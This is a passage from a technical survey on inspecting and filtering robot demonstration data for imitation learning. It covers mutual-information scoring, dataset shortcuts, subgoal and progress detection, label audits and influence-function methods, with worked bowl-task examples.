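| Heights, finger opening and horizontal gripper position | 8 cm | 13 cm |

With heights alone, the moments in D and E both look like A's normal approach. Adding finger opening makes only D look unusual, so a filter would remove D, which is useful, and keep E, which is harmful. Adding horizontal position makes E the more unusual of the two, but a reviewer still can't tell from the distance why either left the path without seeing what follows. In D the gripper goes back for the bowl, and in E it continues to the plate empty.

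A third possibility is that the demonstrator used a rare but valid strategy, such as taking the bowl by its far rim because a cup blocked the near one. That demonstration may be the only one that covers a blocked rim. If the dataset is small and no cups appear during testing, it may instead add an inconsistent example.

Methods treat unusual states differently because they serve different purposes. A nearest-neighbor filter penalizes novel states, whereas EgoGuide rewards them. *RESample* (2025) defines the *support* of a state-action pair as its average similarity to the pairs in successful demonstrations, and uses it to guide exploration toward poorly covered behavior. *Worlds in One Demo* (2026) generates corrective states around a demonstration to help the robot recover after drifting off course. Its plots show a much wider spread of object positions and robot poses once these states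 are added. A filter that measured distance from the original demonstration might remove many of these states.

### Mutual information between states and actions

An inspection method can avoid penalizing unusual states as such by asking how well each state predicts the action. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, do this with a method called DemInf. It uses mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another:

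$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A\mid S)$$

*H*(*A*) is the entropy of the actions over the whole dataset, and *H*(*A*|*S*) is the entropy that remains once the state is known. The difference *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*S*) is high only when the actions are varied but predictable from the state. The first term prevents a trivial solution in which the expert always does the same thing. The second follows from the theorem by Belkhale and colleagues, under which consistent experts are better.

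In a small example, the bowl is to the left of the gripper half the time and to the right the other half, and the only actions are "move left" and "move right". The table gives the entropies in bits.

| Expert's behavior | Action entropy | Entropy given the state | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always toward the bowl | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toward the bowl 90% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
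| Always left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always away from the bowl | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last expert never reaches the bowl but gets a perfect score, because mutual information measures predictability, not success. Hejna and colleagues therefore assume that every demonstration has already passed a check for success.

To score one demonstration, the method calculates how much each of its pairs contributes to the total. In the example, a pair contributes log₂ of *p*(*a*|*s*)/*p*(*a*). When 90% of moves go toward the bowl, each such move contributes 0.85 bits and each move away contributes −2.32. If all the wrong moves come from one operator, that operator's demonstrations get by far the lowest scores. But the score favors whatever most operators do, so if 60% of moves go the wrong way, the wrong moves contribute 0.26 bits and the correct ones −0.32.

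Real states and actions are continuous, so counting exact repetitions doesn't work. Hejna and colleagues first train two variational autoencoders, one for states and one for short sequences of actions. These networks compress data into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. For robomimic's camera images, they produce 16 numbers per state and six per action.

The software then finds each pair's *k*th nearest neighbor. The distance between two pairs is the larger of the gap between their states and the gap between their actions. Within that distance, the software counts *n_s* pairs with similar states and *n_a* pairs with similar actions. Apart from a constant, the pair's contribution is

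$$\hat I(s_i,a_i) = -\psi(n_{s,i}+1)-\psi(n_{a,i}+1)$$

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm. With *k* = 5, suppose the five nearest pairs are the only ones with similar states and also the only ones with similar actions. The contribution is then −3.4. If 40 pairs have similar states and 60 have similar actions, but few have both, state and action say little about each other and the contribution is −7.8.

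Recoveries may still score poorly under this estimate. In a rarely visited state, the fifth-nearest neighbor is far away, so many ordinary actions fall within that distance. This raises the count *n_a* and lowers the score, even if the operator's action was correct.

Hejna and colleagues repeat the calculation on random batches of 1,024 pairs, limit extreme values, and average the results over all steps of a demonstration. They remove only whole demonstrations because some necessary steps are hard to predict. In the better operators' recordings of the nut-and-peg task, the estimate was lowest around the grasp, at about steps 50 to 75, so a filter for individual steps would tend to delete the grasps and keep the easy motion between them.

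### Results of the mutual-information method

The first experiments tested whether DemInf's ranking agreed with human quality labels. With robomimic's exact states, it matched or beat every alternative, though its lead over VIP, a method that estimates progress toward the goal, was small. With camera images, it beat them all. On a real dish-rack loading task with 80 demonstrations, half of them deliberately poor, its ranking was as good as one based on the labels themselves.

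A method's scores may agree well with these labels partly because both are related to the length of the demonstrations. Robomimic's labels describe operators, and the worse operators were slower. The deliberately poor demonstrations on the real robot were also much longer than the good ones. Hejna and colleagues compared DemInf with several learned methods but did not include duration as a baseline.

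On robomimic's can task with camera images, training policies on the selected data raised performance by more than 10% over training on all 300 demonstrations. On the nut-and-peg task, DemInf was the only method that outperformed training on the full dataset. These results average three training runs with 200 rollouts each, so they are more reliable than most in this field.

On real robots, the researchers compared policies trained on the best half of each dataset with policies trained on a random half. The best half gave better results on all four tasks, two with a single arm and two in which a two-armed robot picked up candy. It also gave better results than the full dataset on every task except putting a pen in a cup, where training on all 60 demonstrations worked slightly better than keeping 30. With so few recordings, even poor ones may help a policy learn to interpret images. The researchers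 tested each policy in only 10 or 15 trials.

Hejna and colleagues list pauses as a weakness of their scoring procedure. A robot that stands still is highly predictable, so demonstration C could score higher because of its hesitation. They recommend removing pauses before scoring. The procedure also scores the dataset only once, although deleting a demonstration changes the value of those that remain.

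Low entropy isn't always desirable. *CrowdMAPS* (2026) takes states that a real robot visited and collects several valid actions for each, including ones the robot never carried out. If a cup stands in the way, the labels might include passing it on the left and on the right. Including both makes the actions less predictable, which DemInf scores lower, but it shows the policy that both are valid. One recording of the robot passing on the right among many of it passing on the left is much weaker evidence of this.

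### Which kinds of variety help

Coverage measures usually count all variety equally, but policies gain much more from some kinds than from others. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) summarizes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which generalization improved as a power law with the number of environments and objects, while further demonstrations in the same environment soon added little.

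Amirian and colleagues designed their own dataset for breadth, with 10,124 hours of first-person video from 12,227 people at work. To check whether it was still gaining variety, they put the recordings in random order and found that the last 10% of hours added 356 new people and about 84 new nouns in the task descriptions. They report 15,548 environments, but they count a workshop shared by two colleagues twice. They haven't yet reported policies trained on the data.

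Shi and colleagues tested the policies from their three pretraining samples under changed conditions. With visual distractions, the policy from the fully varied sample scored 0.13 points higher (out of 1) than the one from the sample with few scenes, and 0.09 higher than the one from the sample with few skills. With new objects and surroundings, the differences were 0.13 and 0.08. Variety in scenes therefore seems to matter more than variety in skills, but the comparison isn't quite even because the researchers chose the skills in the few-skills sample for their relevance to the test tasks.

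Adding more data to a varied dataset still helps, but slowly. In the same study, the average score rose from 0.47 with 100,000 pretraining demonstrations to 0.58 with a million. In the fitted curve, the gap to a perfect score is proportional to the number of demonstrations raised to the power −0.08. If that trend continued, halving the gap would take several thousand times as much data.

Variety in robots proved less necessary. Shi and colleagues compared a policy pretrained on one type of robot with another pretrained on Open X-Embodiment, which combines datasets from many laboratories and robots. On a robot that was new to the first policy, both learned five real tasks from 100 demonstrations each. The policy pretrained on one type of robot averaged 0.43, and the other averaged 0.38. The pretraining datasets also differed in quality and consistency, so this doesn't show that variety in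 robots is harmful. The benefit of variety in operators is more doubtful because operators work at different speeds.

Evidence on varying camera positions is mixed. *Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning* (2026) films each demonstration from several positions and argues that this works much like adding scenes. *CLASS* (2025), however, cites findings that even small changes in camera position between demonstrations can substantially reduce performance. A possible explanation is that filming the same motion from several positions can teach the policy that the correct action doesn't depend on the view. If each demonstration is filmed from a different position, the policy may instead link the view to whatever the operator happened to do.

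### Shortcuts in datasets made of separate parts

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the action in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. Suppose a team films every "put the bowl on the plate" demonstration from the left and every "put the bowl in the drawer" demonstration from the right. A policy can then fit the data perfectly by using the camera position and ignoring the instruction. With the camera on the left, such a policy puts the bowl on the plate even when the instruction is to put it in the drawer.

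Xing and colleagues found conditions for this problem in 27 of the datasets that make up Open X-Embodiment. On a t-SNE plot of their first images, these datasets form separate clusters, whereas ordinary image datasets overlap. Each robot dataset also has little internal variety. Even DROID's visual diversity was several orders of magnitude below that of the image datasets. In simulation, the researchers asked three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of its datasets. All three tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task from another dataset.

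The paper also calculates how strongly an irrelevant factor, such as viewpoint, predicts a relevant one, such as the object's position. For two equally large parts that share no viewpoints and no positions, the normalized mutual information is

$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C_{\text{diversity}}+4}$$

where *C*_diversity adds up the entropies of both factors in both parts. If each part has one viewpoint and one position, this sum is 0 and the result is 1, a perfect shortcut. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four positions, combined independently, every entropy is 2 bits. The sum is then 8 and the result falls to one third. Overlap between the parts can reduce it further.

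High mutual information is a fault here, whereas DemInf treats it as a strength. The two methods measure different relationships, but DemInf can't separate actions predicted by the bowl's position from actions predicted by the camera angle, so a dataset full of shortcuts could score well.

In simulated tests, policies relied less on viewpoint when each part of the training data was more varied and the parts differed less from one another. More variety lowered performance when it made viewpoint depend on the task. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own, the success rate of MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model, fell to zero on new combinations of task and viewpoint.

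They then fine-tuned π0, a larger pretrained model, on a real robot arm with two objects, each filmed from a different viewpoint. The model succeeded in 20% of trials when the viewpoints were swapped. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised this to 75%. The extra demonstrations may have helped in other ways, but generating artificial images of the original recordings from the opposite viewpoint also raised success, to 55%, without adding new motions.

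A simple table can reveal such gaps before training. For the bowl example, its rows would be the instructions, its columns the camera positions, and its cells the number of demonstrations:

| Instruction | Camera on the left | Camera on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Put the bowl on the plate | 50 | 0 |
| Put the bowl in the drawer | 0 | 50 |

The two empty cells show which recordings to add. The table shows only links between labeled factors, so it would miss a shortcut based on an unlabeled one, such as afternoon sunlight. Finding out whether a policy uses the camera position requires testing the policy with the combinations swapped.

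## Inspecting subgoals, progress and instructions

A distance between states can show that demonstration E is unusual, but an inspector needs a list of subgoals to show that the robot failed to do something the task requires. A *subgoal* is an intermediate result the task requires, such as holding the bowl before carrying it. A *stage* is the part of the recording that leads up to a subgoal.

### Written conditions

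A simulator stores the position of every object, so an engineer can write each subgoal as a condition that is true or false at every step. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for household tasks. In its task of stacking two bowls in a cabinet, the first subgoal is that one bowl is inside the other, and the second is that both bowls are in the cabinet with the gripper away from them. The software checks only the next subgoal on the list, and the robot keeps credit for a subgoal it has reached even if the condition later stops being true.

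Jülg, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *DuoBench*, use a slightly different rule for two-armed robots:

$$\text{stage}_{t+1} = \max\big(\{\text{stage}_t\}\cup\{k : \text{all conditions of stage } k \text{ hold in } s_t\}\big)$$

Under this formula the stage number never falls, but it can skip a stage. Conditions can also allow steps to be done in different orders. When the task is to put a cube into a chest with a lid, the robot reaches stage 1 by opening the chest or picking up the cube, stage 2 by doing both, and stage 3 by putting the cube inside.

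Both teams wrote these rules to judge rollouts, but the same approach works for demonstrations. Conditions for the bowl task could look like this:

| Subgoal | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reach | The open gripper is within 3 cm of the bowl's rim |
| Grasp | Both fingers touch the bowl |
| Lift | Both fingers touch the bowl, and its base is at least 5 cm above the table |
| Place | The bowl rests on the plate, and the open gripper is at least 5 cm away |

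Every demonstration except E meets all four conditions. E meets the first three, so it gets 75% credit even though the bowl ends up back on the table. Its first unmet subgoal is "place", but the operator made the mistake earlier, while carrying the bowl. Wang and colleagues warn that the first unmet subgoal doesn't identify when a failure began. An additional rule could find that moment in E by flagging any loss of contact before the bowl is on the plate.

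Wang and colleagues checked their conditions by replaying five successful demonstrations for each of four tasks. All 20 reached the subgoals in the expected order. This shows that the conditions accept correct recordings, but the check did not test whether they reject faulty ones. In some failed rollouts of a pan-soaking task, the robot reached every subgoal and still failed the simulator's official test. One possible reason is that a subgoal stays credited once it is reached, so a sponge that leaves the sink again still counts as being in it.

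### Finding stages in real recordings

A real robot's recording doesn't include object positions, and Jülg and colleagues tracked the stages of their real rollouts by hand. Automatic methods use other signs to detect when a stage has ended.

The gripper is the most convenient sign of where one subtask ends and the next begins. *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026) cuts LIBERO demonstrations wherever the gripper grasps or releases something. A vision-language model then receives eight images from each segment and chooses a subtask from a list. It does this several times, and the most frequent answer becomes the label. Voting removes occasional mistakes, but not ones the model makes every time.

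Change-point methods look for moments when the pattern of motion changes. A common one is PELT, which *PRIMT* (2025) uses to divide robot motion into phases. PELT chooses the number of boundaries *M* and their times τ to minimize

$$\sum_{i=0}^{M} C(x_{\tau_i:\tau_{i+1}}) + \beta M$$

where *C* measures how much the signal *x* varies within a segment and β is the price of each boundary. Suppose the gripper's speed over eight steps is 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, and *C* is the sum of squared differences from the segment's mean. The cost without boundaries is 24. Placing a boundary on each side of the pause reduces it to 2β, so PELT adds both whenever β is below 12. Demonstration C's pause would then become a stage of its own, although nothing happens in it. A larger β removes this false stage but may also merge real ones. *Learning Forward & Reverse Skills from a Single Unfinished Demonstration*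 (2026) names such pauses as a general weakness of segmentation methods.

*When to Switch* (2026) applied PELT to demonstrations of ten simulated tasks and found an average of 3.57 change points per demonstration, ranging from 2.19 for selecting fruit to 5.59 for adding a condiment. The change points fell at visible changes, such as the switch from approaching an object to grasping it. PELT finds only the times of these changes. A language model named the stages for the paper's illustrations, and training didn't use the names.

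Comparing recordings of the same task can correct some boundaries. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026) does this to remove unnecessary boundaries and restore ones that a single recording lacks but others have. That would probably remove C's false stage, but it could also give E a boundary for a placement that never happened. *SymSkill* (2025) also uses the objects' speed, which would help with E because the bowl stops moving with the gripper.

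Vision-language models can divide a recording directly. *MobiAgent* (2026) prompts the model for clips that each contain either one journey or one change to an object, with times copied from a clock printed on every frame. The model must not label a change that isn't visible in the recording. In E the arm continues to the plate as usual, so a model relying on the normal order of events might label the last clip "place the bowl". The model must also merge short pauses into the neighboring clip, so C's hesitation would disappear from the labels.

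*ESPADA* (Kim, Pahk and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for deciding which parts of a demonstration can be sped up. It estimates the distance between gripper and object from video, and a vision-language model describes the scene. A language model then uses both to separate precise work from casual movement. On two simulated tasks, the overlap with segments marked by people was 0.26 out of 1, compared with 0.11 for a method based on the entropy of the actions. Some of the disagreement may come from the human labels, since Kim and colleagues consider the segment boundaries subjective.

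Counting stages is an unreliable way to check their boundaries. On an insertion task, removing the distance estimates reduced the overlap from 0.52 to 0.02, but the software still found three segments, the correct number.

To save work, Kim and colleagues label only one demonstration this way. They transfer its labels to the others by stretching and compressing time until the joint movements and commands match. This assumes that every operator does the subtasks in a similar order. E's arm moves much like A's, so E would probably receive A's labels, including one for the final placement.

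### ProgressFlip's segmentation scripts

*ProgressFlip* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent to write a separate segmentation script for each task. Its data include human takeovers, so one recording may contain a failure, several retries and a correction.

A person first gives the agent the subtasks in order and a cue that marks the end of each. For gripper cues, the agent sets thresholds on the robot's sensor data. It uses different thresholds for "closed" and "open" and requires each state to last a minimum time, so a brief flicker doesn't count as a grasp. Other cues concern objects, such as a bottle returning upright after pouring. The sensors don't record the bottle's angle, so the script uses the rotation of the robot's wrist instead. When the robot's motion doesn't show that a subtask has ended, the agent examines camera images.

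| Task | Stage | How the script finds the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pour liquid into a cup | Align the bottle | Wrist rotation first exceeds 60% of its peak |
| Pour liquid into a cup | Pour | Wrist rotation falls below 80% of its peak |
| Clear a table | Empty a dish | The wrist last crosses back past 20% of the path from dustbin to table |
| Stack three bowls | Place a bowl | The gripper opens, and the number of separate objects on the table shows whether the stack succeeded |

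Each stage lasts from the first attempt to the successful one, so the grasp stage in demonstration D would include the miss, the return to the bowl and the second grasp. This makes sense for measuring progress, because the robot doesn't have the bowl until the second grasp. But D then has the same list of stages as A, so an inspector also has to look at how long each stage lasted or how often the gripper closed during it.

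By default, a placing stage ends when the gripper opens. In E, this rule would mark the bowl as placed when it fell. The bowl-stacking script avoids this problem by counting the separate objects on the table, since the number drops by one only after a successful stack. Similarly, the bowl and plate would count as one object after placement in A but would still count as two in E.

Gu and colleagues describe the script for making a whiskey sour in the most detail, although the longest sequence tested on expert demonstrations was clearing a table, with 21 stages. Making a whiskey sour has 17 stages and takes about 2.4 minutes. The script for this task automatically divided all 100 expert demonstrations and 34 of 40 recordings with takeovers; the other six needed manual checking. The automatic check requires the boundaries to be in order and without gaps, but a boundary several seconds off could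 still pass.

### Progress, stalls and reversals

Stages show which subgoals the robot has reached but not how far it has progressed toward the next one. The Siemens feedback system estimates this progress by asking a vision-language model how much of the current stage is complete. Other models learn to estimate progress from the recording's timestamps.

The simplest progress label is the share of time elapsed, so frame 90 of 300 is labeled 30% complete. This is accurate only if the robot advances steadily. During C's pause, the label keeps rising even though nothing changes in the scene.

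Relative methods instead compare two frames and predict how far apart they are in time. Gu and colleagues define the progress from frame *i* to a later frame *j* as

$$\Delta(o_i,o_j) = \frac{1}{H}\,\mathbb{E}[\delta]$$

where δ is the predicted number of frames from *i* to *j*, and *H* is the largest separation used in training. Their usual settings are 32 frames between the two images and an *H* of 64. Normal progress then gives a score of about 0.5, a stall gives about zero, and a reversal gives a negative number.

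Training pairs from expert demonstrations have exact labels because the time between the frames is known. Playing a demonstration backward gives negative examples, but real failures rarely look like a success in reverse. A dropped bowl, for example, doesn't retrace its path to the table. Gu and colleagues therefore also train on the frames before each takeover, when the policy was failing. Elapsed time doesn't show how much progress the policy lost in these frames, so the loss for these pairs is max(0, Δ + 0.1), which is zero whenever the score Δ is −0.1 or lower. Stalls and reversals can both meet this condition, and neither needs an exact label.

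No pair may span the moment of takeover, because the person's correction would count as the policy's progress. Without this restriction, the average score just before takeovers on the whiskey task rose from −0.16 to +0.15, which would make failures look like progress.

On new recordings, the model's AUROC for detecting failures around takeovers was 0.65 in simulation and 0.70 on real robots. None of the six other models exceeded 0.57. All the models trained on these tasks scored above 93% on a test of putting frames in the right order, so a high score on that test is weak evidence that a model can detect failures. Most recordings show steady progress toward the goal, so a model can score well on the ordering test by learning what late frames usually look like.

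Stages helped the model learn progress. When Gu and colleagues trained the model without stages, its AUROC in a separate test on the whiskey task fell from 0.81 to 0.61, and training for the table-clearing task failed completely.

When an expert grasped a bowl again during the stacking task, the score dipped but stayed positive. D would probably produce a similar dip, so comparing each score with the usual level for that stage should flag retries better than a threshold at zero.

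### SCIZOR's two filters

*SCIZOR* (2026), which first appeared in 2025, uses progress estimates to remove individual state-action pairs instead of whole demonstrations. Its progress predictor is self-supervised, so it learns from the recordings without anyone marking the good and bad parts. One filter removes pairs that lack progress toward completing the task, and a second removes redundant pairs.

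C shows why the first filter is useful. The frames at the start and end of the pause are two seconds apart but look almost the same, so a predictor trained on elapsed time would estimate much less than two seconds of progress. Such a predictor can also penalize careful work less than a speed threshold does. If every operator takes two seconds to align a connector, it learns that two seconds is normal for that part of the task. It also learns to treat hesitation before the grasp as normal if most operators hesitate there.

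D is harder to handle. The gripper is above the bowl before the miss and again before the second attempt, so the whole detour adds little progress. A filter could correctly remove the missed grasp but also remove the useful return to the bowl.

The redundancy filter removes state-action pairs that nearly match others in both state and action. It can keep two pairs that have the same view but different actions, and still remove most of a demonstration that repeats the same behavior for the two-hundredth time. Removing copies also gives rare behavior a larger share of the training data, but it may remove repetition that helps a policy average out an operator's tremor.

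Together, the two filters improved the performance of trained policies by an average of 15.4% across several benchmarks, using less data.

### Correct motion with the wrong instruction

None of this helps much with demonstration F unless the inspector compares the motion with the instruction. *Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, August 2026) calls the fault in F an instruction–trajectory mismatch and presents an audit method that looks for such cases by checking the labels of similar recordings.

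The method treats the head camera, the wrist camera and the robot's joint data as separate sources of evidence. For each sensor *m*, an encoder turns the whole recording into a list of numbers, and the software estimates the probability of each possible label *y* in two ways. The *neighbor* estimate is a vote among the 30 most similar recordings, in which closer ones count for more. The *prototype* estimate depends on the distance to the average recording with each label. The software then combines them:

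$$p_m(y) \propto \sqrt{p_m^{\text{neighbor}}(y)\;p_m^{\text{prototype}}(y)}$$

Some sensors give little useful evidence, for example because the arm blocks a camera. The method gives each sensor a weight that depends on the entropy of its estimate:

$$r_m = 1-\frac{H(p_m)}{\log C}, \qquad p(y)\propto\prod_m p_m(y)^{r_m}$$

*C* is the number of possible labels. The weight is 1 if a sensor's data leave only one possible label and 0 if they make all labels equally likely. The next table uses invented numbers for F, with "plate" and "drawer" as the only labels. The percentages are the estimated probability of "plate".

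| Sensor | Neighbors | Prototypes | Combined | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head camera | 90% | 60% | 79% | 0.25 |
| Wrist camera, blocked | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Joint data | 80% | 70% | 75% | 0.19 |

The final estimate is 63% for "plate", so the method flags F's "drawer" label and suggests replacing it. This estimate is lower than those from both useful sensors because their weights add up to less than 1. It works for choosing a label but isn't a reliable measure of confidence.

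Holk and colleagues tested the method on four groups of LIBERO tasks after replacing 30% of the labels with wrong ones. One version put the errors in recordings that resembled another task, and the other put them in clusters of similar recordings. Holk and colleagues also tested the method on two real-robot datasets with 30% random errors. The table gives the AUROC for finding the wrong labels.

| Dataset | Errors | AUROC | Best of three other methods |
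|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | Similar tasks | 0.990 | 0.936 |
| LIBERO-10 | Clusters | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Similar tasks | 0.998 | 0.831 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Clusters | 0.999 | 0.801 |
| LIBERO-Object | Similar tasks | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| LIBERO-Object | Clusters | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| LIBERO-Goal | Similar tasks | 0.992 | 0.783 |
| LIBERO-Goal | Clusters | 0.990 | 0.799 |
| Real robot, bottle and mug | Random | 0.999 | 0.996 |
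| Real robot, tabletop | Random | 0.996 | 0.985 |

When the method correctly flagged a label, its suggested replacement was right every time on LIBERO and 98% and 95% of the time on the two real-robot datasets. The LIBERO results may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same video encoder to choose which labels to corrupt and to find the errors. The real-robot errors didn't depend on the encoder, but people's mistakes are rarely random. If a team files every recording from one day under the wrong instruction, a recording's nearest neighbors may all have the same wrong label. The method also needs a fixed list of instructions with several recordings of each, so it doesn't yet suit datasets where operators write their own descriptions.

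### Discarding or relabeling

After an audit flags a recording, the team can discard it or correct its label. Holk and colleagues compared these options on the tabletop dataset, which has 1,260 demonstrations of looking at, moving to, picking up and placing a mug or a piece of paper. The figures are success rates over 20 rollouts per stage.

| Training data | Look | Move to | Pick up | Place | All |
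|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% wrong labels | 95% | 85% | 65% | 50% | 74% |
| Flagged recordings discarded | 100% | 100% | 75% | 40% | 79% |
| Flagged recordings relabeled | 100% | 100% | 95% | 65% | 90% |

Discarding added only four successes in 80 rollouts, which could easily be chance, while relabeling added 13. Discarding probably helped less because throwing out a recording such as F also removes a correct motion, and learning to place an object takes many demonstrations.

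Relabeling works only if the new labels are right. On the bottle-and-mug dataset, one of the competing methods suggested the correct label for only 67% of the errors it found. The policy trained on its corrections succeeded in 60% of rollouts, compared with 62.5% for the policy trained on uncorrected data. With Holk and colleagues' corrections, the policy succeeded in 77.5%, though each success rate comes from only 40 rollouts.

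Correct labels matter less when a policy can infer the task from the scene. In simulation, discarding flagged recordings raised success on LIBERO-Goal from 59% to 78% but made no clear difference on LIBERO-10 or LIBERO-Object. A policy can often do the LIBERO-Object tasks by recognizing the arrangement of objects and ignoring the instruction, a shortcut similar to those Xing and colleagues found.

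Holk and colleagues therefore kept the LIBERO-Object scenes but asked for a different object. The policy trained on uncorrected labels grasped the usual object in 40% of rollouts and the requested one in 28%. After the audit, these rates were 14% and 41%, an improvement that the standard test did not show.

### Subgoals in the six demonstrations

The table shows what the methods would probably find in the six bowl demonstrations if the recordings show the bowl clearly.

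| Demonstration | Subgoals | Progress | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | All reached | Steady | Matches |
| B, shaking hand | All reached | Mostly steady | Matches |
| C, pause | All reached, grasp two seconds late | Flat during the pause | Matches |
| D, missed grasp | All reached, grasp after a retry | Dips, then recovers | Matches |
| E, dropped bowl | Place not reached | Falls after the release | Probably matches |
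| F, wrong label | All reached for "plate", last one missing for "drawer" | Steady toward the plate | Doesn't match |

E's label probably passes the audit because most of the motion in E resembles other recordings of the same task. An inspector who takes F's subgoals from its written instruction would find that the bowl never reached the drawer. F would then look like a failed demonstration, and a team might discard it even though it only needed a new label.

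A list of completed subgoals may also not show how the operator completed them. D reaches the grasp only after a retry, and under permanent credit the list doesn't show that retry unless the software also records the number of attempts.

An operator may also skip a subgoal and still succeed, for example by sliding the bowl over the plate's low edge without lifting it. Jülg and colleagues' formula would jump to "place" and count the task as complete, while Wang and colleagues' software would stay at the lift stage. The formula's result is more sensible if only the bowl's final position matters, but an inspector who wants to teach lifting needs to know that the lift never happened. Some omissions are correct, as in the bowl-stacking task, where Gu and colleagues' script skips the first two stages if a bowl is already in the center of the table.

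The hardest case is a subgoal reached by a motion that works only in the recorded scene. For example, an operator might push the bowl against a heavy cup to hold the bowl still while the fingers close. Every subgoal is complete, progress is steady and the label is right, but without the cup the same motion would push the bowl away. Software could test for this in simulation by removing the cup and repeating the motion. The software would have to define the motion relative to the bowl, as *SymSkill* does for its reference objects, because fixed commands would fail whenever the bowl moved, even in a good demonstration.

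### The inspector's stages and the expert's intentions

The inspector chooses the subgoals, and the expert may have had something else in mind. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *The Imitator Game* with a video of a person making tea with a tea bag. If nothing in the scene changes, a robot can copy the motion. If the tea bag is somewhere else, the robot has to reach the same result by a different path. With loose leaves, it has to make tea in another way, and with only matcha powder, it has to infer that the person wanted a tea to drink. The recording fits all of these goals, so it can't alone show which one an inspector should check.

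The nine models that Zhou and colleagues tested performed about equally well in the first three situations, but their performance collapsed when they had to achieve the purpose with a different kind of object.

Some stages also depend on the software's settings. Kim and colleagues' prompt specifies three or four segments unless there is strong evidence for another number, and PELT finds more stages when β is low. The stage labels leave out the operator's reasons. An operator who lifts the bowl high may be avoiding a cup or trying to see the plate better, but the inspector's list contains only "lift", so the unusual height could look like a mistake.

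## Scoring demonstrations by their effect on a trained policy

Another group of methods trains a policy first and then estimates which demonstrations helped or hurt it. Smoothness, coverage and subgoals describe only the recording, whereas under these methods a pause or a detour counts as a fault only if it affects the policy.

The most direct approach is *leave-one-out retraining*. An engineer removes one demonstration, trains a new policy on the rest and compares its success rate with the original policy's. This usually takes far too long. Agia and colleagues needed about 15 hours on two graphics processors to fine-tune π0, a vision-language-action model. Repeating that for each of 160 demonstrations would take about 100 days. The results would also be hard to interpret, because removing one demonstration in 160 may change the success rate less than chance variation between training runs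 does. If two useful demonstrations are nearly identical, removing either one changes little, so both look worthless.

### The influence function

An *influence function* estimates the effect of leaving an example out without retraining. It starts by asking how the policy's parameters θ would move if one training example *z* counted slightly more. Let L(θ) be the average training loss and ℓ(z; θ) the loss on that example. With a small extra weight ε on *z*, training would find the parameters θ(ε) that minimize L(θ) + εℓ(z; θ). The slope is zero at a minimum, so

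$$\nabla L(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z;\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -\mathbf{H}^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

**H** is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum. Where the loss is nearly flat, a small push from one example moves the parameters a long way.

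For any quantity *f* that depends on the parameters, such as the loss on a test example, the chain rule gives the influence score:

$$\Psi(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\,\mathbf{H}^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z;\theta)$$

Removing one of *n* examples changes its weight by −1/*n*, so *f* should change by about −Ψ/*n*.

To see how accurate this approximation is, suppose a policy's only parameter is how far the gripper descends, and the loss is half the squared error. Four demonstrations descend 10 cm and a fifth descends 15 cm, so the best value is the average, 11 cm. The Hessian is 1 and the fifth demonstration's gradient is −4, so its influence on the parameter is 4. The formula predicts that removing it will lower the parameter by 4/5, or 0.8 cm, but the true change is 1 cm. With 99 demonstrations at 10 cm and one at 15 cm, the prediction is 0.0495 cm and the true change is 0.05 cm. The approximation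 works well when the removed data is a small part of the dataset, which is not the case when a team discards half of it.

The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss is smooth and the Hessian is invertible. Large neural networks rarely meet these conditions exactly. For a model with 3.3 billion parameters, the Hessian would have about 10¹⁹ entries, so all practical methods approximate it or leave it out.

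### CUPID

CUPID, the method of Agia and colleagues, uses the policy's expected return *J* as the quantity *f*. A successful rollout has a return *R* of +1 and a failed one has −1. Nobody can differentiate *J* directly, because it depends on how the bowl, the table and the robot respond. But the parameters affect a rollout only by making its actions more or less likely. A standard result from reinforcement learning therefore gives the gradient as an average over rollouts τ:

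$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a'|s')\right]$$

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it, 100 times in the simulated experiments and 25 times on the real robot, and mark each rollout +1 or −1.
3. For every training pair (s, a) and every action a′ that the policy took in a state s′, compute the *action influence*, which estimates how more weight on the training pair would change the log probability of that action.
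4. For each demonstration, add up the action influences on each rollout, multiply the sum by the rollout's outcome, and average over the rollouts.
5. Rank the demonstrations. Then remove the lowest from the dataset, or add the highest from a new batch.

In symbols, the action influence and the score of a demonstration ξ are

$$\Psi_a = -\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a'|s')^{\top}\,\mathbf{H}^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(s,a;\theta)$$

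$$\Psi(\xi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{R(\tau_i)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau_i}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a$$

where *m* is the number of rollouts and *T* is the number of steps in each recording.

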